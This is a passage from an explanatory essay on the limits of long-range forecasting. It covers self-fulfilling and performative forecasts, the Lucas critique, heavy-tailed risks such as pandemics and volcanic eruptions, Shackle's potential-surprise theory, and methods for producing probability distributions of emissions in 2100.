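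Both are examples of **reflexivity**, the dependence of an outcome on what people believe or are told about it. Before Dessai and Hulme, the economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in 1928, when many of his colleagues hoped that new statistical methods would let them forecast the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument that any forecast published with authority and reach would change what people did and so invalidate itself. A forecaster could try to allow for the reaction, but people would then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

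### A forecast that allows for the reaction

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed how to avoid this regress in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon published a similar result about election forecasts in the same year. If *F* is the published forecast and *R*(*F*) is the outcome that follows it, the forecast comes true when *R*(*F*) = *F*.

Suppose the forecast *F* and the outcome *R*(*F*) both lie between 0 and 100, and *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. When the forecast is 0, the gap *R*(*F*) − *F* can't be negative, because the outcome can't be below 0. When the forecast is 100, the gap can't be positive, because the outcome can't be above 100. Since the gap changes without jumping, it must be zero for at least one forecast, and that forecast comes true even though people react to it.

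The simplest case is a straight line, *R*(*F*) = *a* + *bF*. Imagine an agency that forecasts how many gigawatts of power stations companies will build next year. The companies build *a* gigawatts whatever the agency publishes, plus *b* gigawatts for every gigawatt in the forecast. Setting *F* equal to *a* + *bF* gives the correct forecast:

*F** = *a*/(1 − *b*)

With *a* = 20 and *b* = 0.5, the correct forecast is 40. If an agency ignores the reaction and publishes 20, companies will build 30. If it publishes 30 the following year, they will build 35, and if it then publishes 35, they will build 37.5. The error halves each time, so the regress that worried Morgenstern converges on 40.

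This works only if *b* is between −1 and 1. Suppose that companies avoid crowded markets, so that *a* = 100 and *b* = −1.5. The correct forecast is again 40, but if the agency first publishes 44, companies build 34. Publishing 34 leads them to build 49, and publishing 49 leads them to build 26.5. The error grows by half each time, so the agency will never find the correct forecast by publishing last year's result.

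A value of *b* just below 1 also causes a problem, because small differences in *b* then change the correct forecast a lot. With *a* = 4, the correct forecast is 40 if *b* is 0.90, 50 if it is 0.92 and 80 if it is 0.95, and nobody can measure companies' reactions that precisely. The agency could still appear accurate. If *b* is 0.95 and it publishes 40, companies build 42, even though the correct forecast was 80. When most people follow a forecast, almost any forecast nearly comes true, so the agency's good record would be poor evidence that it understands the market. If *b* reaches 1, companies always build 4 gigawatts more than the forecast, until they run out of factories or sites.

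### Jumps and unknown reactions

Political reactions often change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a government will pass a strict climate law if forecast emissions exceed 40 billion tonnes. Emissions will be 25 billion tonnes with the law and 45 billion without it. Any forecast above 40 billion then leads to emissions of 25 billion, and any forecast of 40 billion or less leads to 45 billion, so no single-figure forecast can come true.

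The forecaster can still be right on average by choosing between two forecasts at random. If the forecaster publishes 40 three times out of four and 40.1 the rest of the time, the average outcome is (0.75 × 45) + (0.25 × 25) = 40, very close to the average forecast. This doesn't help anyone planning a power station, because each forecast is wrong by at least 5 billion tonnes.

Perdomo (2025) proves a much more general result of this kind in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. If outcomes stay within a fixed range, a forecaster who may randomise can learn to publish forecasts that are calibrated on average, even if small changes in the forecast can sharply change people's reactions and the forecaster doesn't know those reactions beforehand. Perdomo and others began this line of research, called **performative prediction**, in 2020 to study machine-learning models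 that change the data they predict.

Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be useless. In one example, the true chance of an event is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches between 50% and a number slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of about 0.25, no better than someone who always says 50%. A forecaster who always says 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time and score 0.01. Forecasters therefore score best by pushing events towards a predictable result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering" and distinguish it from learning about the world as it is.

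Forecasters also have to discover how people react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole of *R*, including how much people will believe the forecast. Suppose half the companies in the power station example (*a* = 20, *b* = 0.5) ignore the agency. Then *b* falls to 0.25 and the correct forecast falls from 40 to about 27. If the agency still publishes 40, companies will build 30.

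Palacio-Vera's own model suggests that people's reactions to a forecast matter more in some situations than in others. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like customers in a bank run. Both groups revise their expectations after a mistake. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe the public one. When everyone is a tracker, a correct public forecast depends on the forecaster's credibility. If everybody believes the forecast, it can come true even if nobody could have predicted the outcome in private.

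Economists have also found cases in which no correct forecast exists. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) examined a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. It found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast might not exist unless it used only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo's result is more encouraging, but it needs many rounds of forecasts and outcomes. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many. Reducing it to about one percentage point could take around 10,000 rounds. A hospital that predicts heart disease may see that many patients, but a forecaster of emissions in 2100 will see only one outcome.

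The fixed-point results therefore refute the claim that reactions always make a published forecast wrong, but they don't provide a practical method for forecasting 2100. How much reactions matter depends on the quantity being forecast. Few couples consult a population forecast before having a child, so *b* is probably close to zero. If it were 0.05, a forecaster who ignored it would miss by only 5%. Emissions are harder to forecast, because people often publish such forecasts to persuade governments to change emissions.

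### Do energy scenarios shape what people build?

There is some evidence that people act on energy scenarios. Göke and colleagues draw on the sociologist Jens Beckert, who argues that economic forecasts are rarely accurate and serve mainly to coordinate people. Companies and governments that plan from the same forecast make compatible decisions, and if those decisions turn out badly, they can blame the forecast. Göke and colleagues think energy scenarios have the same function. A scenario has to be credible, but not necessarily accurate, to influence decisions.

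Göke and colleagues' best example is France, which expanded nuclear power in the 1970s. Prominent scenarios had projected a large rise in electricity demand, based on a mistaken assumption about how demand depends on economic growth. The state-owned power company then promoted electric heating, and demand rose after all. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the scenarios. The company had built so many reactors that it had its own reasons to sell more electricity. Göke and colleagues also take the case from earlier histories and don't compare France to a country that had different scenarios.

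Opponents of nuclear power in several European countries responded with their own methods, which forecast constant demand. Governments eventually took these forecasts into account, and the forecasts proved much more accurate. Göke and colleagues see this as a correction of biased models. But if governments planned for constant demand, their policies may also have helped keep it constant, and the accuracy would then not be due to better forecasting alone.

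People coordinate less well when scenarios disagree. Germany's official target was for renewables to supply 65% of electricity by 2030, while the policies in place would have achieved only about 55% and some groups called for up to 100%. Göke and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discouraged investment in renewables, storage and electric transport, but they don't measure the effect. If they are right, publishing a wide range of scenarios keeps investors from all planning for the same future, a drawback that scenario builders seldom discuss.

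Scenarios without probabilities can also influence people. The International Energy Agency says it has no long-term forecast, but Göke and colleagues report that decision makers treat its scenarios as predictions. They suggest that higher solar projections could have encouraged more investment in solar, although this is conjecture.

Financial markets provide a better-documented case. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by MacKenzie and Millo on a formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. The formula "made itself true" because traders used it. MacKenzie distinguishes models that people merely use, models that change behaviour, and models that make the world more like themselves. The energy cases suggest that scenarios change behaviour, but only the French case gives much reason to think that a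 scenario made the world more like itself.

### Conditional forecasts and the Lucas critique

Popper accepted predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", and said his argument was compatible with testing economic theories this way. Conditional forecasts also avoid some of the problems caused by people's reactions. In the climate law example, the statement "without the law, emissions will be 45 billion tonnes" may persuade the government to pass the law. Emissions then fall to 25 billion tonnes, but the statement was still correct.

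The economist Robert Lucas identified a problem that conditional forecasts do not avoid. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he argued that people's behaviour depends on the policies they expect, so a relationship estimated under one policy may change when the government adopts another. The best-known case concerns inflation and unemployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they are related as follows:

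unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a hypothetical economy, inflation has stayed near 2% for years and everyone expects it to stay there. An economist who looks only at the published inflation and unemployment figures finds that unemployment equals 6 − 0.5 × inflation, and predicts that raising inflation to 6% would cut unemployment from 5% to 3%. At first unemployment does fall, because workers have agreed to wages that assume 2% inflation, so prices rise faster than wages and employers hire more people. Then workers come to expect 6% inflation and ask for higher wages. Unemployment returns to 5%, and inflation stays higher than before.

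The economist's conditional forecast failed, even though its condition was met, because the policy changed people's expectations. A model that included expectations could have predicted that unemployment would fall and then rise again, if the economist knew how quickly people would revise their expectations. Lucas's critique is therefore an argument for modelling expectations and does not rule out forecasting the effects of policy.

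The same problem affects forecasts of a carbon tax's effects. Past data mostly show how drivers responded to fuel prices that rose and fell. Someone who expects the price to come down again has little reason to buy a different car, so a tax that drivers believe is permanent could reduce fuel use by much more than the data suggest. If they expect the next government to abolish it, the effect could be much smaller.

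People's expectations complicate the compromise of assuming a policy and estimating probabilities for everything else. How people respond to a carbon tax depends partly on how long they expect it to last. A forecaster can leave out the probability that the tax will survive, but still has to specify how likely drivers and investors think that is.

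## What limits do unforeseeable events set?

A forecaster may understand people's expectations perfectly and still be wrong because of a pandemic or a war. How much such events limit forecasting depends on what people know about them beforehand. Some kinds of event happen at a roughly known rate, so only their timing is a surprise. Other kinds are familiar, but nobody knows how often they happen or how bad they can get. There are also kinds that nobody has thought of yet.

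The same event can be more or less surprising depending on how people describe it. In 2010, "there will be another pandemic before 2050" would have been a fairly safe forecast. The chance of one that killed more than ten million people was much harder to estimate, because there have been few epidemics of that size. As Popper's argument implies, nobody in 1950 could have assigned a probability to a collapse of the internet.

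### Events with a known frequency

If an event has the same chance *h* of happening every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. With a yearly chance of 1%, the chance of at least one event in 75 years is

1 − 0.99^75 = 0.53

A forecaster can include the event in a forecast for 2100 without predicting the year it will happen, by simulating thousands of futures in which it has a 1% chance of occurring each year. About 47% of the futures will contain no event, 36% will contain one and 17% will contain more than one.

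In *Neglecting future sporadic volcanic eruptions underestimates climate uncertainty*, Chim, Aubry and colleagues used ice cores and satellite data covering 11,500 years to generate 1,000 possible sequences of eruptions up to 2100, and ran each through a simple climate model. They also cite an estimate from ice cores that this century has a 16.5% chance, or about 0.18% a year, of an eruption releasing at least as much sulphur dioxide as Tambora did in 1815. Tambora cooled the world by 0.8 °C and caused famine on three continents.

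Most disasters have much shorter records. Suppose a kind of disaster could have happened at any time in the past hundred years but never did. Even if its yearly chance were 3%, a century without one would have a probability of 5%, so a forecaster with only this record can't confidently rule out any yearly chance below about 3%. Over the next 75 years, a yearly chance of 3% gives a 90% chance of at least one disaster, while a yearly chance of 0.1% gives only 7%. The forecaster can average over the possible rates, but the answer will depend heavily on the weight given to each.

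### Why short records say little about extremes

The size of an event can be even harder to estimate than its frequency. The tallest of fifty people accounts for only about 2% of their combined height, so leaving that person out hardly changes the average. But in a **heavy-tailed** distribution, a few extreme cases can make up much of the total.

In an invented example, every epidemic kills at least 1,000 people, and the chance that one kills more than *x* thousand is *x*^(−1.2). Half of all epidemics then kill fewer than 1,800 people, but the average is 6,000. One epidemic in fifty kills more than 26,000, and in the long run these account for slightly over half of all deaths. Yet a record of fifty epidemics has a 36% chance of containing none this large. Someone estimating the average from such a record would typically get about 2,900, less than half the true value.

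The 1.2 in this formula is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If the exponent is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so the average of the recorded cases never settles on a value, however long the record becomes.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that had each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 but the average was 4.9 million, and the Black Death alone accounted for roughly two-fifths of the deaths. They estimated the exponent at about 0.6, which implies an infinite average. An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the true average must be finite. After allowing for that limit, they put it at 7 million.

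The same data fit other distributions. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve and the average is finite. Corral simulated 72 epidemics from it, and the results looked almost exactly like the historical record. For the 21 epidemics that killed more than 350,000 people, the data could not show that the log-normal fitted better than a power law such as the one in the invented example. So even 2,500 years of history are not enough to tell whether the average is finite.

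The choice of distribution greatly affects forecasts. In 2020, when COVID-19 had killed about a million people, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* estimated the expected final toll given the deaths so far. The estimate was infinite under the power law and finite under the log-normal. Capping the power law at the world's population also makes the estimate finite, but most of the expected deaths then come from outcomes worse than the Black Death.

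Small errors in a growth rate can produce such tails. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that the growth rate of an epidemic can have a thin tail even when the death toll has a very heavy one. Suppose that the total growth *r* exceeds any value *y* with probability e^(−*λy*), and that deaths are *X* = e^*r*. Then

P(*X* > *x*) = P(*r* > ln *x*) = e^(−*λ* ln *x*) = *x*^(−*λ*)

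which is a power law with exponent *λ*.

Economies also grow exponentially, but their long-run growth rates vary much less. If a forecaster's error in average growth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a percentage point a year, output after 75 years has a log-normal distribution whose average is only 7% above its median. Heavy tails are therefore a serious problem for forecasts of disasters but a much smaller one for forecasts of ordinary growth.

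### Taleb's black swans

In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Taleb used the term "black swan" for an event that lies outside normal expectations, has extreme consequences and seems explicable afterwards. The name comes from the example of people who had seen only white swans and so had no reason to expect a black one. Taleb argued that such rare events shape much of history, while forecasters learn mostly from ordinary years. Their forecasts may therefore be accurate for a long time and then fail when the stakes are highest.

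Taleb had already suggested in *The Black Swan* that pandemics have heavy tails, so COVID-19 is not a good example of a black swan. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) used the pandemic to argue against forecasting a single number of deaths. They say that for a power law with an exponent of 1.13, it takes 10^14 observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations would for a bell curve.

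This is a strong argument against single-figure forecasts but a weaker one against probabilities. Taleb and colleagues accept that forecasters can sometimes estimate the chance of passing a given threshold, and that the Brier score suits such yes-or-no questions. They object that this chance does not show how far beyond the threshold the outcome will be. In the invented example, 5% of epidemics kill more than 12,000 people, and those epidemics kill about 73,000 on average, six times the threshold. On a bell curve, the values beyond the corresponding threshold are on average only 25% further from the centre than the threshold is. A 90% interval can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still exclude the outcomes that cause most of the harm.

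### Shackle's incomplete list

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle objected on more basic grounds that probabilities have to add up to 1, so anyone who assigns them needs a complete list of possible outcomes. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, explains what happens if the list is incomplete. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the forecaster then thinks of a fourth and gives it 0.1. The other three now have to share 0.9, even though the forecaster has learned nothing that counts against them.

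Updating probabilities with new evidence doesn't solve the problem of unforeseeable events. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes an urn contains only red and black balls and then draws a yellow one. The standard method of updating can't raise a probability from zero, so the person has to discard the old probabilities and start again with a new list of possibilities.

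Shackle thought incomplete lists of possible outcomes did the most damage in what he called crucial decisions, which permanently change the circumstances in which people make them. Derbyshire applies this to Britain in early 2020, when the government modelled the spread of COVID-19 before imposing a strict quarantine. By one estimate, acting a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. The delay also removed the chance to contain the outbreak with little harm.

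But this example doesn't really support Shackle's objection, because everyone had already listed rapid spread as a possibility. The models underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. Cases increase 7-fold in two weeks if they double every five days, but 25-fold if they double every three days. A probability range that included both rates would have shown the danger of waiting.

Shackle wanted people to rate each outcome by how much it would surprise them, for instance from 0 for "perfectly possible" to 10 for "astonishing". These ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so adding a newly imagined outcome leaves the others unchanged. In the 1980s he wrote to Shell's chief economist, Michael Jefferson, of an "essential unity" between this theory and the company's scenarios. Shell had left out probabilities because they discouraged staff from examining unlikely but damaging futures.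 The company credited the scenarios with preparing it for the oil crises of the 1970s.

Ratings of surprise, like judgments of plausibility, can't provide the weights needed to combine scenarios into a forecast, and nobody can check them for calibration.

### Can probabilities make room for the unknown?

Defenders of probability can add a category for everything they haven't thought of, like the "something else" scenario described earlier. The risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick proposed this in 1981, though they admitted that somebody still has to choose the category's probability. Shackle called it an "insidious fallacy" to think that such a category was enough. People also tend to set its probability too low. Derbyshire describes someone whose estimate of the chance of being late tomorrow is lower than the sum of their estimates for oversleeping, traffic and other separate causes.

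If the category for unforeseen outcomes has a probability of 5% and a newly discovered outcome should have a probability of 20%, the combined probability of the known outcomes has to fall from 95% to 80%. Derbyshire worries that a dangerous outcome could then get too little attention. Yet if the probabilities of all the known outcomes fall in proportion, a probability of 10% drops only to 8.4%, which would rarely change a decision. A proportional reduction is harder to justify when the discovery affects some outcomes more than others. A cheap new source of energy, for example, would make a future that relies on coal less likely but might not affect population growth.

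Forecasters can also avoid listing causes, as they do when they forecast growth without describing future inventions. For example, they can divide emissions into three ranges that cover every possibility: below 20 billion tonnes, from 20 to 40 billion, and above 40 billion. Shackle's objection therefore applies more to a list of stories about the future than to ranges of a quantity. Forecasters still have to decide how likely each range is, and may get this badly wrong if they haven't thought of an important cause.

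Some economic modellers take the common precaution of widening the prediction interval, but it is hard to know by how much and on which side. Large eruptions cool the climate, so allowing for them extends the range of a temperature forecast mainly downwards. When Chim and colleagues included them, average warming for 2030 to 2050 was 1.5 °C, with a 90% range for volcanic uncertainty of 1.2 to 1.6 °C. Widening the range equally on both sides would have overstated the chance of unusual warmth. If nobody has thought of an event, forecasters can't tell even which side of the range to widen.

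Earlier forecasts went wrong partly because of events nobody had foreseen, so the size of their errors gives some evidence about the effect of such events. If a quarter of past prediction intervals failed to contain the outcome, a forecaster has good reason to widen the next one, even without knowing what will go wrong.

This works well for forecasts a few years ahead, because there are many to check. A century of records contains only one complete 75-year period, and a record that short may well lack the largest surprises. No record can include a disaster that left nobody to keep records. The rate of surprises can also change. Taleb and colleagues warn that the gaps between past pandemics are a poor guide now that people travel much more.

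### Does the weather analogy hold?

Defenders of social forecasting often compare it to weather forecasting. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* notes that even unreliable short-term weather forecasts can have great economic value. Mercure and colleagues defend leaving out wars and elections by pointing out that weather forecasters leave out volcanic eruptions.

The comparison is misleading when extended from days to decades. An event with a yearly chance of 1% has a less than 0.01% chance of happening during a three-day forecast, so the forecaster can safely ignore it, but over 75 years the chance is 53%.

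The chance that such an event affects emissions in 2100 depends on how long its effect lasts. If the effect lasts only five years, the event must happen in the last five years before 2100, which has a 5% chance. If the effect is permanent, the event can happen at any time during the 75 years, and the chance is 53%.

For global temperature, the volcano comparison works well over the long run. Chim and colleagues found that eruptions accounted for as much as 49% of the uncertainty in 2029, but only 4 to 8% in 2100. The cooling from each eruption fades within years, while uncertainty about emissions and the climate's response keeps growing. Leaving out the timing of eruptions still matters for single years. When Chim and colleagues included it, the chance of at least one year-to-year drop of 0.3 °C by 2100 rose from 5–15% to 50–70%.

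Standard projections include a constant amount of volcanic cooling, based on the average for 1850 to 2014. Chim, Aubry and colleagues (2023), in *Climate projections very likely underestimate future volcanic forcing and its climatic effects*, estimate a 95% chance that eruptions will release more sulphur dioxide per year between 2015 and 2100 than they did in that period. The 165-year average is misleading because the period was too short to represent the largest eruptions properly, and people missed many small ones before satellites existed.

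COVID-19 lowered emissions temporarily, much as a volcanic eruption lowers temperature. World carbon dioxide emissions fell by roughly 5% in 2020 and were almost back to their earlier level a year later. But Russia's emissions fell sharply after the Soviet Union collapsed and are still below their 1990 level. A forecaster of emissions in 2100 can therefore leave out most brief recessions and perhaps most pandemics, but the weather analogy fails for political upheavals with lasting effects.

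### Surprises in scenarios

Most scenario sets contain only gradual change, although scenario writers should find surprises easier to include because they don't need a complete list of futures or a probability for each one. *Global Discontinuity* (2023) calls this pattern "continuity bias" and finds it in the IPCC's SRES scenarios, which excluded surprises and disasters, and in the later SSPs. It quotes critics who complained that the SSP storylines "all run on like clockwork" to the end of the century.

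The article gives four reasons. Many researchers assume that shocks average out over time, and scientists are reluctant to speculate. Governments take part in many assessments and want scenarios that every country can accept. Finally, integrated assessment models use smoothly changing equations that are fitted to the past and keep the same form throughout the century.

There have been exceptions. In the 1990s the Global Scenario Group wrote some futures in which societies broke down and others in which their values and institutions changed profoundly. Other researchers added "wild cards" to existing scenarios, including a pandemic and the collapse of the internet. *Global Discontinuity* calls for more such work, with more varied participants, richer stories and models that can represent sudden change. It notes that scenarios written in response to COVID-19 would arrive too late to help with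 that pandemic.

The article's case against smooth scenarios is convincing about preparing for shocks but less convincing about the long run. It defines a discontinuity as a lasting change in how a society works, rather than a temporary disturbance. Yet after COVID-19, its main recent example, world emissions returned to roughly their earlier path. The article also recommends that scenario writers avoid probabilities, but it calls continuity "arguably the least plausible" future of all, which is a judgment about likelihood, and gives no frequencies to support it.

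Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, offers a more precise way to add disruption. The method starts by scoring how strongly each factor pushes another towards a given state, from −3 to +3. If a high carbon price scores +2 for low emissions and cheap coal scores −3, low emissions get a total of −1. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total. A computer moves factors step by step towards those states in each period, which produces a pathway.

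Ross applied the method to a transition away from fossil fuels, with 15 factors that could each take three states. The scores came from panels of experts simulated by AI. Ross then ran 500 pathways for each version of the following tests:

| Type of run | What changes |
|---|---|
| One-off shock | A stronger disturbance hits in 2030 |
| Extremes | The table and the strength of shocks differ between three storylines |
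| Unexpected outcomes | The scores vary at random, by more in later periods, and shocks also occur |
| Random shocks only | Disturbances occur throughout, around one central table |

In the runs with uncertain scores, 14 of the 500 pathways (2.8%) ended with high emissions, compared with none or almost none in the other runs. An analyst who relied on the central table would therefore have missed this outcome. In the one-off shock runs, an average of 43% of periods ended in an inconsistent state, which suggests that the system often had not settled after a disturbance. But some of that inconsistency arose because Ross had limited the number of steps the computer could take in each period.

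Ross says that these percentages are not probabilities. The central table makes most pathways move towards net-zero emissions, and different scores or shock sizes could change the 2.8% considerably. The method also can't produce an event that involves a factor missing from the table. Without disease in the table, no run would have included COVID-19. Ross suggests asking more people for missing factors, or including uncertain ones in only some of the runs, but someone would still have to think of each factor first.

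## How are probability distributions for the year 2100 produced?

Ross did not treat the shares of simulated pathways as probabilities, but other researchers have published full probability distributions for 2100. Most of them use the Kaya identity, which takes its name from the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

emissions = population × income per person × emissions per unit of income

Researchers call the last factor **carbon intensity**. The formula is true by definition because population and income cancel out, so all the uncertainty is in the three factors. Researchers have estimated this uncertainty from historical data, expert opinion, economic models and the price of carbon permits.

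### Extrapolating from past data

Demographers at the United Nations forecast population, the first factor. For each country, they model how fast fertility falls from a high level and where it eventually settles. Their model is Bayesian, which means that they start with a range of possible values for each unknown number and narrow that range as data arrive. It is also hierarchical, which means that each country has its own values but the demographers assume that these follow a worldwide pattern. They can therefore use evidence from other countries where a country's own records are poor. They simulate many paths for fertility, life expectancy and migration, and calculate the population that would result from each. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, they put the world's population in 2100 at about 10.2 billion, with an 80% chance that it would peak before then. The forecast is weakest on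 whether birth rates recover from very low levels, because few countries have had such low fertility for long.

Income is harder to forecast. The economists Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson fitted a Bayesian model to income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, using only the slow movements in the data and not booms and recessions. In their model, each country's income has a part that it shares with the rest of the world and a part of its own. Some countries catch up with the others so slowly that they may not converge within a century. The model's ranges for a hundred years ahead are still very wide. Müller and Watson had earlier devised a method for forecasting American economic series 10 to 75 years ahead. *Carbon dioxide emission-intensity in climate projections* suggested using that method to attach approximate probabilities to the socio-economic paths in climate scenarios.

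The statisticians Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery forecast all three factors in 2021, using data up to 2015. Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2025), in *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2024. Their method has five steps:

1. They take simulated population paths from the UN's model.
2. They simulate income per person. The United States follows a random walk with an upward drift, and other countries move towards the American level at their own rates.
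3. They simulate each country's carbon intensity as a steady percentage decline with temporary deviations.
4. They multiply the three factors for each of 157 countries, and repeat this 1,000 times.
5. They convert total emissions into warming, at about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a standard deviation of 0.18 °C.

For example, if countries met their first pledges under the Paris Agreement and kept cutting at the same rate, the middle estimate of emissions from 2025 to 2100 would be 1,366 billion tonnes. Those emissions would add about 0.6 °C to the 1.5 °C of warming reached in 2024, for a total of 2.1 °C.

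Jiang and colleagues give a 90% range of 7 to 25 billion tonnes for emissions in 2100 if current trends continue. With data only up to 2015, the same method gave 15 to 71 billion. The range dropped mainly because the world's carbon intensity fell by 3.1% a year after 2015, compared with 1.1% a year between 1960 and 2015.

This is a very large revision for nine years of data. The new median estimate is roughly 14 billion tonnes, which is 64% below 2024 emissions and slightly below the bottom of the old range. The old forecast gave a 5% chance of emissions ending up below that range, and the new one gives at least a 50% chance. If the old forecast was right, the chance of such a revision was therefore at most 10%. This suggests that one of the two ranges may be too narrow, though 10% is not low enough to prove that the method is faulty. The new range depends on each country's trend in carbon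 intensity continuing for another 75 years, and the model has no structural breaks.

Jiang and colleagues put the chance of staying below 2 °C at 17% on current trends. If every country met its second, stricter Paris pledge and kept cutting emissions at the same rate, the chance would be 53%, or 41% if the United States did not take part. Jiang and colleagues don't estimate how likely governments are to do any of this beyond 2030.

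### A small simulation

A simplified version of the calculation shows where the extreme outcomes come from. Suppose that the world emits 38 billion tonnes in 2025, and that average growth rates up to 2100 follow bell curves:

| Factor | Average growth a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.3% | 0.15 points |
| Income per person | 1.7% | 0.7 points |
| Carbon intensity | −2.0% | 0.6 points |

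The spreads are invented, but the averages resemble past trends. *Limiting warming to 2 C requires emissions reductions 80% above Paris Agreement*, Liu and Raftery's summary of their study, reports that over sixty years carbon intensity in most countries fell by just under 2% a year while economic output grew by about 2%.

A computer draws one growth rate for each factor, adds them to get a total rate *g*, and calculates emissions in 2100 as 38 × e^(75*g*). It repeats this many thousands of times. Because the three average growth rates add up to zero, half the results are above 38 billion tonnes and half are below.

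The calculation also requires an assumption about whether the factors move together. If fast growth lets countries replace old power stations sooner, carbon intensity will tend to fall faster when incomes rise faster, which is a negative correlation. If growth comes mainly from coal-fired industry, the correlation is positive. The table compares the results with 126 billion tonnes, the emissions in 2100 under SSP5-8.5, the highest-emission scenario of the previous generation.

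| Correlation between growth in income and in carbon intensity | 90% range in 2100 (billion tonnes) | Chance of more than 126 billion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17 to 87 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 12 to 120 | 4.4% |
| +0.5 | 9 to 155 | 8.0% |

The middle estimate is 38 billion tonnes in every row, but the chance of the extreme outcome varies ninefold. The correlation matters more when the threshold is further from the middle estimate. If carbon intensity falls by 3% a year instead of 2%, the chance of passing 126 billion tonnes is 1.1% with a correlation of +0.5 and 0.006% with −0.5, about a 200-fold difference.

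Jiang and colleagues estimate income and carbon intensity together, so the correlation between the two comes from past data. That correlation could easily be different later in the century, because the data contain few examples of rich countries growing quickly while abandoning fossil fuels.

### Asking experts

Some researchers prefer to survey experts. Christensen (2015) gave two reasons for surveying economists about long-run growth: historical data are limited and contain measurement errors, and the processes behind growth change over time, so simulations based on past data may not be informative enough.

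Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus published the results in 2018, alongside a statistical forecast. *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions, climate change* (2018), their universities' account of the study, reports a median forecast of 2.03% annual growth in income per person from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At the median rate, income per person in 2100 would be six times its 2010 level. It would be 2.3 times that level if growth were one standard deviation lower, and 16 times if growth were one standard deviation higher.

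In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) asked experts directly about emissions in 2100. They divided emissions into six ranges and showed experts two ranges at a time, because most people are bad at stating probabilities for a list of ranges and their numbers often add up to more than 100%. For each of the 15 pairs, the expert judged which range was more likely and by how much.

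The answers usually contradict one another slightly. Suppose that an expert comparing three ranges calls low emissions 3 times as likely as medium, medium 2 times as likely as high, and low 5 times as likely as high. The last answer should have been 6. To find the best compromise, the researchers take the geometric mean of each range's ratios, including its ratio of 1 to itself:

low: (1 × 3 × 5)^(1/3) = 2.47

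medium: (1/3 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) = 0.87

high: (1/5 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.46

Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 65%, 23% and 12%.

Ho and colleagues did this with 66 experts in three groups. When the experts were told to assume mild climate policy at best, the typical middle estimate in each group was between 54 and 71 billion tonnes. Two of the groups also made estimates assuming the policies of the Paris Agreement, and their typical middle estimates fell to between 46 and 57 billion. Very few experts considered all the ranges equally likely, which is evidence against Wigley and Raper's decision to give published scenarios equal weights.

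One of the researchers was Detlef van Vuuren, who later helped design the new climate scenarios. Some experts the researchers approached refused to take part because they objected to assigning probabilities to scenarios. Most participants were confident in their own answers but expected other experts to disagree.

Ho and colleagues also worry about groupthink. Many of the experts had worked on the SSP scenarios, and the first two groups saw a chart of those scenarios while they answered. The third group gave similar answers without seeing the chart, so it probably had little effect. But the scenarios could still have influenced experts who had spent years working with them.

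### Combining statistics and expert judgement

The most widely used set of probabilities comes from Resources for the Future (RFF), an American research institute. Its researchers wanted to estimate the social cost of carbon, the value of the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes. Much of that damage happens after 2100, so the projections continue to 2300. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, Rennert and colleagues (2022) explain that the projections also had to allow for future changes in technology and policy, and to link population, economic output and emissions.

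The RFF team projected population with a statistical model. It projected income by adjusting the results of Müller, Stock and Watson's model using a survey of experts. It then asked a second group of experts about emissions, telling them to take into account how they expected climate policy to develop. The result is a set of 10,000 equally probable futures.

This method includes the probability of a policy, which Mercure and colleagues left out. But the experts estimate it implicitly, so nobody else can separate what they expected of governments from what they expected of technology. The team also censored the extremes of the statistical growth model because they were so wide one to three centuries ahead, according to an appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon*, the paper that introduced the projections. The frequency of very rich or very poor futures therefore depends partly on where the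 team set the cutoffs.

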